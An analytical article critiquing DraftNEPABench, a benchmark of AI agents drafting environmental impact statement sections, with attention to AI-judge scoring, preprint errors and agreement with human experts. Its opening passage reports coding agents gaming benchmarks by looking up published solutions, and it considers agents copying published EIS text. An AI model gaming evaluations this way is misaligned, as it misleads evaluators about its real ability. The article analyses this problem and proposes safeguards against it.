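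Programming tests are a closer comparison, because they also use real work whose results are already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells AI coding software. The agents had to fix bugs that programmers had already fixed, and they often looked up the published solution. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with normal access and 73.0% when Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project's history. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was less than one point. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, but its own model had the largest drop on that benchmark, which makes the finding more credible.

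The models in DraftNEPABench are older than either of these, so they may have been less likely to search for answers. But finding a published EIS takes little ingenuity when the task already involves looking for documents. The problem could be worse for anyone who reruns the benchmark with current agents, since scores might rise partly because those agents are better at finding the published section.

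Leakage would also distort the comparison with the baselines. A model that had memorised an EIS during training could use it in either setup, but only the agents could search for one, and any answers they found would exaggerate their lead.

Researchers could check whether an agent copied from the published section if they have kept records of its searches and the files it opened. Without those records, they could look for long runs of identical words in the draft and the published section, after setting aside wording that both took from the same source. Much of the Los Alamos section, for example, relies on a 2015 document, so an agent using that document could write a very similar draft without copying the section.

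For future tests, Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments and open search records. For DraftNEPABench, that would mean downloading the source documents in advance, keeping the answer files elsewhere and blocking the rest of the web. Blocking only the final EIS wouldn't be enough, because agencies usually publish a draft version first with much of the same text, and copies can appear in collections such as the 140,000 NEPA documents that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has released for download. The disadvantage is that agents could no longer look up regulations that had changed since the source documents were written, which a careful human writer would do.

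## How AI judges scored the drafts, and what they found

Grading 3,060 drafts by hand would have taken specialists far too long, so Acharya and colleagues used language models for most of the grading. The AI judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same models that wrote the drafts, so each judge graded some of its own drafts.

### The scoring procedure

The judges scored one draft at a time against the task's rubric, rather than picking the better of two, and gave reasons for their scores that the researchers could check. Acharya and colleagues used detailed criteria because earlier research had found that AI judges grade more consistently when they assess one narrow point at a time.

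An AI judge can give the same text a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next, so each of the three judges scored every draft five times. Each system wrote five drafts per task, so it received 75 scorings per task. Across 102 tasks and six systems, the total was 45,900 scorings.

Repetition averages out chance variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judges make every time. For example, an outdated figure in an answer key can lower all 75 scores even if the drafts are correct. The averages describe a typical draft, but an agency that asked for a single draft would also want to know how bad the worst of the five was, which the paper doesn't report.

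The paper doesn't mention giving the judges the source documents. Without them, a judge can see that a draft and the published section give different acreages for a site, but can't check whether the report cited in the draft contains the draft's figure.

The paper doesn't give a formula for the overall score. Claude Code's four category scores average 3.88, but its overall score is 3.75, which is closer to its accuracy score. The researchers probably averaged the individual criteria, which would give accuracy more weight because it has the most criteria in rubrics like the one for Los Alamos.

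### Overall scores

| System | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Sonnet judge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline, GPT-5 | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| Retrieval baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 2.28 | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| Retrieval baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 2.22 |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 3.04 | 3.65 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.74 | 3.16 | 2.80 | 2.90 |
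| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.44 | 4.04 | 3.76 | 3.75 |

Every agent scored higher than every baseline under all three judges. On the rubric's scale, Claude Code's average was closer to 4 (mostly correct) than to 3 (partially correct), while the baselines' averages were closest to 2 (incomplete).

Each model also scored higher as an agent than with retrieval. GPT-5 rose from 2.41 to 3.27 in Codex CLI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2.21 to 2.90. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, rising from 2.22 to 3.75. It had scored slightly below GPT-5 with retrieval, so ranking the models by their retrieval scores would have been a poor guide to choosing an agent.

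The GPT-5 comparison may not be fully comparable. Acharya and colleagues ran GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting in Codex CLI but don't give the setting for the baseline. If the baseline used a lower setting, some of the 0.86 came from extra reasoning.

The size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on the judge. On average, the agents outscored the baselines by 0.72 points under the GPT-5 judge and by 1.31 under the Gemini judge. The judges gave the baselines mostly similar scores, so the difference comes from their scores for the agents. Codex CLI's drafts, for example, averaged 3.04 from one judge and 3.65 from another. The finding that the agents outscored the baselines is therefore much more reliable than any particular number.

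The paper doesn't include significance tests, but the spreads it reports allow a rough check. If the 102 tasks count as only 22 independent ones, one for each EIS, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 0.4 points. Claude Code's lead over Codex CLI (0.48) is slightly larger than that, and Codex CLI's lead over Gemini CLI (0.37) is slightly smaller. This estimate is cautious, because all the agents attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Still, second place is less certain than first, and the human experts put Gemini CLI ahead of Codex CLI.

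OpenAI published a chart of average scores by lead agency. Most of the agencies have five tasks, all from one EIS, so the chart is weak evidence that AI suits one agency's work better than another's. A low score may only mean that one project had awkward source documents. Codex CLI is the only agent named in the text of the announcement, so someone who read only the text wouldn't learn that a competitor's product had scored higher.

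### Did the judges favour their own makers?

The rankings give little sign that the AI judges preferred text from their own models. A judge might do so, perhaps because the style is familiar or because the text has the same gaps in knowledge as the judge. All three judges ranked Claude Code first, Codex CLI second and Gemini CLI third, so the GPT-5 judge put Anthropic's agent above OpenAI's and the Gemini judge put Google's agent last.

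A judge could still inflate the scores of its own company's agent without changing the ranking. A possible sign of this is that Claude Code did better, relative to the other agents, when the judge was also from Anthropic. It led Codex CLI by 0.66 points under the Sonnet judge, compared with 0.40 under the GPT-5 judge and 0.39 under the Gemini judge. Its lead was wider under the Sonnet judge in all four categories, especially accuracy, where it was 0.78, compared with 0.41 and 0.47 under the other two.

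The Gemini and GPT-5 judges gave their own companies' agents no similar advantage. The Gemini judge scored Gemini CLI 0.49 below Codex CLI, a wider gap than the 0.30 under each of the other judges. The GPT-5 judge put Codex CLI almost exactly as far behind Claude Code as the Gemini judge did.

The baseline scores are also evidence against a simple preference for familiar writing. The Sonnet judge gave Sonnet's own retrieval drafts the lowest score of the three, 2.13. If the judge liked Sonnet's style wherever it appeared, those drafts should have benefited too. It may instead reward something Claude Code does particularly well, but three judges are too few to tell.

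Any such bias has little effect on the result. Without the Sonnet judge, Claude Code averages 3.74 and Codex CLI about 3.35, so Claude Code's lead shrinks from 0.48 to roughly 0.40.

Acharya and colleagues take the consistent rankings as evidence that the scores reflect real differences in ability rather than the preferences of particular judges. That argument works only for preferences that vary from judge to judge. If all three judges liked longer drafts, for example, they would agree and still be wrong. Human graders are a better check on shared preferences, and they also scored Claude Code highest.

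### Results by category

The combined scores below cover the four categories. Clarity has two columns because the preprint's combined clarity scores are inconsistent with the individual judges' scores. The second clarity column is a simple average of the three judges' scores.

| System | Accuracy | Clarity (preprint) | Clarity (average of judges) | Reference | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
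| Retrieval baseline, GPT-5 | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.04 | 1.63 |
| Retrieval baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.68 | 4.10 | 3.74 | 2.61 | 1.63 |
| Retrieval baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.72 | 4.02 | 3.70 | 2.71 | 1.46 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 3.23 | 3.52 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 3.78 | 2.37 | 3.38 |
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 4.44 | 3.64 | 3.88 |

Accuracy matters most for an EIS, and it was the lowest-scoring category for Codex CLI and Claude Code. Claude Code averaged 3.47, Codex CLI 2.92 and Gemini CLI 2.62. Even the Gemini judge, the most generous to the agents, gave Claude Code only 3.71. All three baselines scored below 2. Using an agent therefore improved accuracy a great deal, but a specialist would still have to check the drafts fact by fact. Acharya and colleagues call accuracy the main obstacle to relying on agents to draft a section from start to finish.

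The agents' largest gains were in **structure**. Sonnet's score rose from 1.46 with retrieval to 3.88 in Claude Code, and the other two models gained more than 1.7 points each. The baselines scored low even though their prompts included the full task instruction, and a model doesn't need to search a report to write five paragraphs in the right order. One possible reason is that the category also covers whether a draft has all its required components. A baseline that retrieved nothing about Technical Area 52 might leave out that paragraph and lose marks for structure as well as accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding more material rather than organising it better.

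The baselines wrote almost as clearly as the agents. The GPT-5 judge scored all three baselines above Gemini CLI on clarity, and also scored GPT-5 with retrieval above Codex CLI. Clear writing with poor accuracy is a practical problem, because a manager who isn't a hydrologist may trust a well-written groundwater section that has the wrong figures. Harvard's D3 institute, which studies digital technology in business, made a similar point about DRACO, a 2026 test of AI research reports. It found that AI was best at producing polished, well-organised text, which is where non-specialists find errors hardest to spot.

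**Reference.** Acharya and colleagues write that the agents generally cited relevant information more appropriately, which is true of Claude Code, but the other two agents' results are weaker. Each cell in the table below gives a model's score with retrieval, then its score as an agent.

| Model and agent | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 3.05 → 2.66 | 3.16 → 3.71 | 3.03 → 3.43 |
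| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 2.42 → 2.10 | 2.85 → 2.58 | 2.66 → 2.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 2.75 → 3.05 | 2.75 → 4.00 | 2.69 → 3.94 |

The GPT-5 judge scored GPT-5's citations higher with retrieval than in Codex CLI, but the other two judges found the opposite. All three judges scored Gemini CLI below every baseline, including its own model's. The GPT-5 judge scored even Claude Code no higher than GPT-5's retrieval drafts, with both at 3.05.

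The paper doesn't explain why an agent with more access to the sources would cite them less well. Agents may lose track of where a fact came from as they convert files, take notes and rewrite. The category may also reward how references look. Every task instruction lists the source documents, so a baseline could copy them into a tidy reference list even if it had used few of them, and a judge without the sources would have trouble noticing. To find out, a person would need to check a sample of citations against the documents they name, which would also be more useful to an agency than a score from 1 to 5.

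### Tasks that people find harder

One would expect agents to do worse on the sections that the specialists rated as more effort for a person (level 4 is the highest), but their scores held steady or rose. These are averages across the three judges:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.61 | 3.64 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Codex CLI | 3.15 | 3.19 | 3.35 | 3.42 |
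| Gemini CLI | 2.79 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Retrieval baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.18 | 2.14 |

From level 1 to level 4, Sonnet's baseline score fell slightly while Claude Code's rose, so the gap between them grew from about 1.35 points to 1.79. The agent's extra searching and revision seem to have helped most on the sections that take people longest.

Acharya and colleagues suggest that tasks that are complex for people may give an agent more structure, clearer constraints or more explicit context. For example, a specialist who assigns a complicated section on a mine's effects might list every alternative and every kind of effect to cover, giving the agent a detailed outline. This is plausible, but Acharya and colleagues didn't test it. Someone could start by using the public task files to check whether tasks with longer instructions got higher scores.

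Easier marking could also partly explain the agents' better scores on level 4 sections. A level 1 section on land use may contain dozens of exact figures, and a judge can easily spot a wrong acreage. Level 4 sections contain more prediction and judgement. If both the draft and the published section conclude that the effects on fish would be minor and temporary, the judge may give a high score even if the draft's reasoning is poor. The human experts found simpler sections more suitable for drafting with agents, which gives some support to this explanation.

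The rise is also small, at about 0.3 points for each agent. Scores within a single level typically varied by 0.5 to 1 point, and level 4 has only 17 tasks. The ratings don't appear to have predicted where agents would struggle, so an agency has little basis for assuming that AI is safe for its easy sections and risky for its hard ones, or the reverse.

### Errors in the preprint

In the preprint's table of scores by difficulty, the two rows that should show how the Sonnet judge scored the GPT-5 and Gemini baselines instead contain exact copies of the scores the GPT-5 and Gemini judges gave the Sonnet baseline. Someone probably swapped the judge and the model when making the table.

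The main results confirm that these are the wrong numbers. The first copied row averages 2.33 when weighted by the number of tasks at each difficulty level. That matches the GPT-5 judge's overall score for the Sonnet baseline, whereas the Sonnet judge's score for the GPT-5 baseline was 2.27. The preprint doesn't include the correct figures by level. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the baselines' scores were flat or fell slightly as difficulty rose, and the remaining rows still support this.

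The other error is in the combined clarity scores. The three judges gave GPT-5's retrieval drafts 4.04, 3.95 and 3.46, but the preprint gives a combined score of 4.11, which is higher than any average of those numbers could be. The other two baselines have the same problem. The agents' combined scores are possible, but each is about 0.1 higher than a simple average, compared with about 0.3 for the baselines. The error therefore makes the agents' advantage in clarity look smaller than it was. Codex CLI leads its own baseline by 0.09 in the preprint and by 0.28 using simple averages.

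The discussion of accuracy also mixes scores from different judges, comparing Claude Code's 3.71 from Gemini with the best baseline's 2.01 from GPT-5, a gap of 1.70. When the same judge scores both systems, the gap is 1.10 under GPT-5 and 1.82 under Gemini.

These errors don't change the ranking, and the combined overall scores match the averages of the three judges' scores to within 0.01. It isn't clear whether the conference version corrects the errors. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes the research as peer-reviewed, but the conference's page for the work by Acharya and colleagues has only a summary, an abstract and details of the talk, with no tables to compare. For the clarity scores and the baselines' results by difficulty, it is safer to quote the individual judges' figures or recalculate from the released code.

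### Newer models

There appear to be no published results for 2026 models on DraftNEPABench. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported no new runs in its June release, and the dataset description by Acharya and colleagues has no leaderboard. They acknowledge that all three companies had released more capable models since the study began and that new results might differ. Current agents would probably do better, but nobody has shown by how much, or whether they would improve in accuracy or in categories where the older agents already did well.

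Tests of other professional work give a rough idea of what newer agents can do. The closest to EIS drafting is *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can write software documentation that experienced technical writers would accept. Its 292 items come from real open-source projects. In each one, the agent sees the project's files and a trigger, such as a change to the code, and must decide whether the documentation needs an update. The agent gets one attempt to write the update if one is needed, and must otherwise leave the text alone.

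The rubrics cover accuracy, completeness and whether the new text is in the right place, and Liu and colleagues checked them with people who maintain the projects. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100 on the 117 items held back for the final test, where 100 means meeting every requirement. This suggests that agents in September 2026 still fell well short of professional standards in at least one kind of technical writing. The score can't be converted to DraftNEPABench's scale, and the test also measures whether agents know when not to write, which DraftNEPABench doesn't.

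Results on design work look much better. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), an unrelated benchmark, tests whether agents can turn a client's changing requirements into finished design files. One agent, Astra, completed all 43 test conditions, and another, Claude, completed 35. But some files that earned full marks for structure still had possible errors in their content, much as DraftNEPABench's agents did better on structure than on accuracy. Experts haven't yet checked the scoring, so completing a condition doesn't mean a professional would accept the work.

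A third test is closer to how a government office might use an agent. *Read and Ignore* (2026) put agents in public service scenarios and found that the main near-term risks were unfinished work and documents that contradicted the records. The agents read the files but didn't act when they could decide what to do, and acted without reading the files when they were instructed to act. A European university used the test to help choose an assistant for advising applicants. It gave no credit for producing a lot of documents and counted any document that contradicted the records as a failure. An agency choosing a drafting agent could score drafts the same way against its own source documents.

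None of these tests had specialists grade finished environmental documents, so they are no substitute for running DraftNEPABench again. The choice of judges would affect the results of a new run. The GPT-5 and Gemini judges differed by about 0.6 points on the same Claude Code drafts, which is more than Claude Code's lead over Codex CLI. If a team tested a 2026 agent with 2026 judges and compared its score with 3.75, a change in the judges' strictness could be mistaken for progress or obscure it. Using the original judges, if their makers still offer them, or having the new judges grade the 2025 drafts as well would avoid this problem. Clarity scores would be of little use either way, since the Gemini judge already gave Claude Code 4.74 out of 5, but accuracy has much more room for improvement.

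## What the human experts found, and how far they agreed with the AI judges

AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so Acharya and colleagues had human specialists grade some of the drafts. They sampled 25 of the 102 tasks and took one draft from each agent per task, 75 in all. The specialists used the same rubrics as the AI judges.

The main grader for each task was its author expert, the specialist who had written the instruction and the rubric. The researchers acknowledge that one would normally choose someone else, but few people have the expertise to grade any particular section. To check for bias, an external expert who hadn't written the task also graded one of each task's three drafts, picked at random. External experts graded eight more drafts, for a total of 33.

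The researchers anonymised the drafts so that graders couldn't favour a particular company's agent, but the graders could still assume that every draft came from an AI system. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on tasks from many occupations, used a stricter method. Its experts ranked unlabelled work by people and by AI, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. Unlike a score from 1 to 5, this ranking directly compares AI work with a professional's.

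The experts did not grade any drafts from the retrieval baselines, so the finding that agents outscore these simpler systems comes entirely from AI judges. The difference in scores was wide enough that human graders would probably have found a gap too.

### Choosing the best of five drafts

Each agent wrote five drafts per task, too many for the experts to read, so the researchers used the AI judges' scores to choose one. They averaged each judge's five scores for a draft, then averaged across the three judges, and chose the draft with the highest result.

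Suppose an agent has written five drafts of a section on airport noise. The GPT-5 judge scores the third draft 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3.4. The Gemini and Sonnet judges' scores for the same draft average 4.2 and 3.8, so its final score, the mean of the three averages, is 3.8. The other four drafts score 3.1, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.5. The expert receives the third draft, the highest-scoring one, although the average for all five is only 3.4.

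The experts therefore scored the attempt that the AI judges rated best out of an agent's five. An agency that asked for one draft would, on average, get a worse one. It couldn't easily pick the best of several drafts the same way, because the judges compared each draft with the published section, which doesn't exist yet for a new project.

The size of this effect depends on how well the judges can tell the drafts apart. In the example, the third draft leads the average by 0.4 points, but some of that lead is probably luck. When scores are noisy, the top scorer is usually not as good as its score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem, choosing the best-scoring change to an AI system. The expected real lead is the measured lead multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes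 from real differences in quality. If that share were one half, the third draft's expected real lead would be about 0.2 points.

The selection probably raised the experts' scores, but perhaps not by much. If the judges couldn't tell the drafts apart, the choice would be random and the experts would see typical drafts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates this with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first, but a judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, for an expected quality of about 0.74. Such a judge can still look good overall if it can tell easy questions from hard ones. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents and found that they were less accurate at picking the correct answer from several than at comparing it with one alternative.

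The judges' own scores do not settle this. The paper prints judge scores for the 25 tasks next to the experts' scores. If the judge scores were for the selected drafts, they should be higher than the judges' averages for all drafts, yet none of the nine differs from the corresponding average by more than 0.05. For example, the Gemini judge gave Claude Code 4.03 in the sample and 4.04 overall. Perhaps an agent's five drafts usually scored almost the same, or the sampled tasks were harder. Or the printed scores may cover all five drafts, in which case the paper compares the experts' scores for the best draft with the judges' scores for a typical one.

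### Agreement on first place only

These are the average scores for the 25 tasks:

| Agent | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Sonnet judge | Author experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.41 | 4.03 | 3.71 | 4.10 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.75 | 3.43 |
| Codex CLI | 3.05 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.19 |

The experts scored Claude Code highest, as all three AI judges did. Its score of 4.10 is just above the rubric's level for a mostly correct draft.

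The experts and the AI judges disagreed about second place. Every judge scored Codex CLI higher than Gemini CLI, by 0.31 to 0.49 points, while the experts scored Gemini CLI higher by 0.24. Acharya and colleagues write that Codex CLI "generally ranked second" and describe the agreement on the overall ranking as moderate to strong, but their table supports that agreement only for first place.

With 25 tasks and the spread of scores in the paper, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is roughly 0.4 points. Claude Code's leads of 0.67 over Gemini CLI and 0.91 over Codex CLI are well outside that margin. Gemini CLI's lead over Codex CLI is within it and could be due to chance, so the experts' sample is too small to settle which of those two is better. The AI judges' order is less likely to be due to chance, because Codex CLI led under every judge, both in the sample and across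 all 102 tasks.

The judges' agreement is still only weak evidence that Codex CLI writes better drafts, because AI judges can share an interpretation of a rubric that specialists don't. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI model rewrite the parts of scoring rubrics that AI judges disagreed about most. On one of three test sets, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change.

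The category scores show where the experts and judges differed. In each cell below, the first number is the AI judges' average across all 102 tasks and the second is the author experts' average across the 25 sampled tasks. The judges' clarity figures are simple averages of the three judges' scores.

| Agent | Accuracy | Clarity | Reference | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 → 4.12 | 4.44 → 4.09 | 3.64 → 4.08 | 3.88 → 3.94 |
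| Gemini CLI | 2.62 → 3.30 | 3.78 → 3.62 | 2.37 → 2.76 | 3.38 → 3.75 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 → 3.06 | 4.10 → 3.18 | 3.23 → 3.22 | 3.52 → 3.43 |

The experts and the judges differed most on Codex CLI's clarity, which the experts scored 0.92 points lower. The experts also preferred Gemini CLI on accuracy and structure, and Codex CLI stayed ahead only on references. The paper doesn't explain the low clarity score. The experts described Codex CLI's drafts as concise, and very compressed writing might meet a rubric's criteria for formal, objective language and still be hard to follow.

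Other researchers have also found that AI judges are less reliable on subjective criteria. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people graded answers to questions about culture. On quality, the AI judges agreed with the people 88% as well as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%.

The more important disagreement was over accuracy, where the experts scored Claude Code and Gemini CLI about two thirds of a point higher than the AI judges did. Accuracy was Claude Code's lowest-scoring category with the judges but its highest with the experts. The paper's claim that accuracy is the main obstacle therefore depends heavily on the AI judges' scores, at least for the best agent, although the experts also found errors in that agent's data.

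Several things could have raised the experts' accuracy scores. They read selected drafts and were allowed to accept information newer than the published section. They may also be more forgiving of partial answers than the AI judges. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar pattern when AI judges and experts checked research plans against rubrics. When the experts decided that a plan failed a requirement, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but the judges also failed plans on requirements that the experts considered met. The researchers attribute this to people and AI judges interpreting partly met requirements differently.

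The experts may also have missed errors. A person reading several pages about a familiar subject can easily overlook a wrong acreage, while an AI judge comparing the draft with the published section may catch it. DraftNEPABench doesn't report how long the experts spent on each draft or whether they checked figures against the source documents.

### How far apart the scores were on each draft

A judge and an expert can give an agent the same average score while disagreeing about nearly every draft. To measure this, Acharya and colleagues used the mean absolute difference (MAD), the average size of the gap between two graders' scores. If J is the judge's score for a draft, E is the expert's, and there are n drafts, then:

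MAD = (|J₁ − E₁| + |J₂ − E₂| + … + |Jₙ − Eₙ|) ÷ n

The vertical bars mean that the direction of each gap doesn't matter, so a draft scored one point too high can't cancel out a draft scored one point too low.

The measure comes from *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025), which calls it mean absolute error and uses it to compare AI judges with human examiners on Brazil's bar exam. For the five parts of one labour law exam, the examiner gave 3.90, 1.25, 0.60, 1.15 and 1.25 marks, and OpenAI's o1 model gave 4.30, 1.25, 0.70, 1.25 and 0.65. The gaps are 0.40, 0, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60, which add up to 1.20, so the MAD is 1.20 ÷ 5 = 0.24. Both totals are 8.15, so comparing only the totals would have suggested perfect agreement.

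The table below gives the MADs for DraftNEPABench. The number in brackets is the experts' average score minus the judge's, so a plus sign means the experts gave higher scores.

| Agent | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.86 (+0.69) | 0.54 (+0.07) | 0.79 (+0.39) |
| Gemini CLI | 0.84 (+0.70) | 0.71 (+0.27) | 0.85 (+0.68) |
| Codex CLI | 0.67 (+0.14) | 0.83 (−0.46) | 0.56 (+0.13) |

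The MADs range from 0.54 to 0.86, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 4, but the experts' scores for the agents are also close together. All nine MADs are more than twice the 0.24 points that separate Gemini CLI from Codex CLI, and most are larger than Claude Code's 0.67-point lead over Gemini CLI. So a judge's score for one draft by each agent would be a poor basis for choosing between the agents.

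Averages over many drafts are more reliable because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one agent. The GPT-5 judge scored Gemini CLI 0.70 points lower than the experts did, but Codex CLI only 0.14 lower. That is a bias of 0.56 points towards Codex CLI, which is larger than the 0.32-point lead this judge gave it. The other two judges had similar biases.

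Claude Code's first place is much more certain. Compared with the experts, every AI judge was harsher on Claude Code than on Codex CLI, so correcting for this would widen Claude Code's lead over Codex CLI. Its lead over Gemini CLI would stay about the same or shrink, but only to the 0.67 that the experts found.

The MADs also provide little evidence that the judges can tell a good draft from a bad one by the same agent. The experts' scores for Claude Code averaged 4.10, with a standard deviation of 0.59. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, giving every Claude Code draft 4.10 would produce a MAD of about 0.47, lower than that of any of the three judges. Using the experts' averages for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in the same way would produce MADs of about 0.52 and 0.64, also lower than any judge's. This comparison is unfair to the judges because it requires knowing the experts' averages in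 advance. It still matters because the judges had to tell an agent's drafts apart when they chose the best of five.

Acharya and colleagues don't report a correlation, which would test this better by showing whether the drafts that experts scored higher also got higher scores from the judges. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, reports a correlation of 0.96 between its judges and a security expert, and a mean absolute error of 0.15.

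It would also help to know how far two experts differ, because no judge can match every expert if the experts disagree. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, two of the three AI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 for the judges and 0.59 for the experts. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. DraftNEPABench's AI judges would look about as good as a second expert if its experts typically differed by 0.7 points, but poor if the experts differed by only 0.3.

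### Author experts and external experts

The 33 drafts that external experts scored could have provided this baseline. Acharya and colleagues used MAD to compare the two groups of experts but don't give the values. They report moderate to strong agreement, strongest on Claude Code's drafts and weakest on Codex CLI's. With three agents, each comparison covers only about 11 drafts, so the difference between agents may be due to chance.

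The external experts scored accuracy more strictly than the author experts, who were stricter on structure and references. The two groups gave similar scores for clarity. The author experts were probably stricter on structure because they had specified it and would notice a missing paragraph.

The researchers conclude that the author experts didn't systematically inflate the scores. That seems right for the overall scores, since the author experts were harsher than the external experts in two categories and more generous in one. But they were more generous on accuracy, the category that matters most. They may have reasonably forgiven missing facts they knew were trivial, or they may have been too lenient. Either way, part of the gap between the author experts and the AI judges on accuracy may come from who did the grading. External experts would probably have given Claude Code less than 4.12.

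The check is also limited because external experts used the author's rubric. If a rubric left out something important, both experts would probably overlook it, and adding more graders wouldn't fix that. Asking a second specialist to write a separate rubric for the same section would show how much the scores depend on the author's choices.

### What the experts said about each agent

Acharya and colleagues also summarise the problems that came up repeatedly during the grading. They didn't count or formally classify the comments, so the summary describes kinds of error but not how common they were.

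Gemini CLI's drafts followed the prescribed outline, developed logically and kept a professional tone, but their content was weaker. The experts found misplaced data, vague geography, inaccurate in-text citations, and generic NEPA language where a section needed terms specific to the project. For instance, a sentence saying that construction "may temporarily affect local wildlife" would fit almost any EIS, while a useful one would name the species, the place and the season. The experts' scores match these comments, with 3.75 for structure but only 2.76 for references.

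Codex CLI wrote concisely and usually got the outline right, but the usefulness of its drafts varied widely. The experts could use some of the text as it stood, but other drafts needed heavy revision, which was sometimes more work than writing the section without AI. Codex CLI repeatedly had trouble combining data from several sources and citing them correctly. Its overall scores from the experts still varied less than Gemini CLI's, with a standard deviation of 0.65 compared with 0.80. How much rewriting a draft needs may depend on things the rubric doesn't measure well. For example, one wrong assumption that runs through a draft may take longer to fix than several separate mistakes.

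The experts liked Claude Code's drafts best. They praised the order of the subsections, the transitions and the readable introductions, and found that Claude Code generally used data, locations and references more correctly than the other agents. In several cases, they judged a draft to be at least as good as the published section. However, they were reading selected drafts, and some of the published sections had missing citations or outdated information. The experts also found occasional errors in the data and thought the drafts were wordy, which is a problem because the law limits the length of an EIS.

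### Which sections went best

Agents did best on descriptions of present conditions that need little analysis. Acharya and colleagues give air quality as an example and say Claude Code handled such sections particularly well. A description of air quality often consists largely of pollution measurements and the legal limits that apply to them, so much of the work is finding the right tables. Results were less consistent for sections that required close integration of data, cross-references to other material, or analytical judgement.

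There is little evidence for this pattern. The full benchmark has only six air quality tasks, so the experts' sample of 25 can't have included many of them. Six of the sampled tasks shared a topic, such as scenery, with another task, which let the researchers compare similar sections. But those sections came from different projects and agencies and varied in scope, detail and tone, so a difference in quality could come from the project rather than the topic.

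The pattern also conflicts with the AI judges' scores, which were slightly higher for the sections that people find harder to write. This may be because the judges gave credit for reaching the published conclusion, while the experts also considered how much of the reasoning someone would have to redo. The experts' scores for each difficulty level would help test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include them.

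## The claimed 15% saving in drafting time

When OpenAI announced the benchmark in February 2026, it said 19 experts had found that coding agents could speed up drafting by "as much as 1 to 5 hours per subsection", or "up to roughly 15%" of drafting time. Both figures are upper limits on a potential saving and cover only drafting.

News coverage reported the claim less precisely. TechInformed reported a reduction of roughly 15%, without the "up to". gentic.news' *AI Meets Infrastructure* (2026) had a headline about cutting federal permitting time by 15%, which would be a much larger saving. OpenAI encouraged this reading by mentioning the potential to reduce "infrastructure permitting timelines" in its own subheading.

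### Where the figures come from

The preprint contains neither figure. Acharya and colleagues timed the agents, which averaged about 8 to 14 minutes per task, but they report no test in which people drafted sections with and without AI. The closest measure is the specialists' rating of each section's expected effort, which is not given in hours.

The project's other documents don't give a method for the figure either. Acharya and colleagues don't mention time savings in their conference abstract, or list drafting hours among the data recorded for each task in their description of the public dataset. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Resources and Publications* page for PermitAI, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, has no timing study. The laboratory's slides on the programme repeat OpenAI's sentence almost word for word, but narrow "drafting time" to "EIS section drafting time".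 The sentence is on a slide about WriteNEPA, the laboratory's own drafting tool, although the study tested commercial agents. The laboratory's June news release gives no hours or percentage.

The specialists most likely arrived at the 15% figure by reading some drafts and estimating how much time they would save. Their estimates are useful because they have written EIS sections themselves. But OpenAI's word "found" suggests a measurement, and such estimates can easily be too high. A specialist can see from a finished draft which pages they won't have to write, but doesn't yet know how long it will take to check every acreage and citation.

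It is also unclear whether all 19 experts gave an estimate, or which agents their estimates covered. OpenAI names only Codex CLI, but the experts graded anonymised drafts from all three agents. OpenAI does not say whether the saving accounts for the time spent writing the agent's instructions and checking its work.

### What the hours imply

If 5 hours is 15% of the drafting time, the whole subsection takes about 33 hours (5 ÷ 0.15), or roughly four working days. If 1 hour is 15%, the subsection takes a little under 7 hours. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 15% applies to both ends of the 1-to-5-hour range, and saving 1 hour out of 33 would be only 3%.

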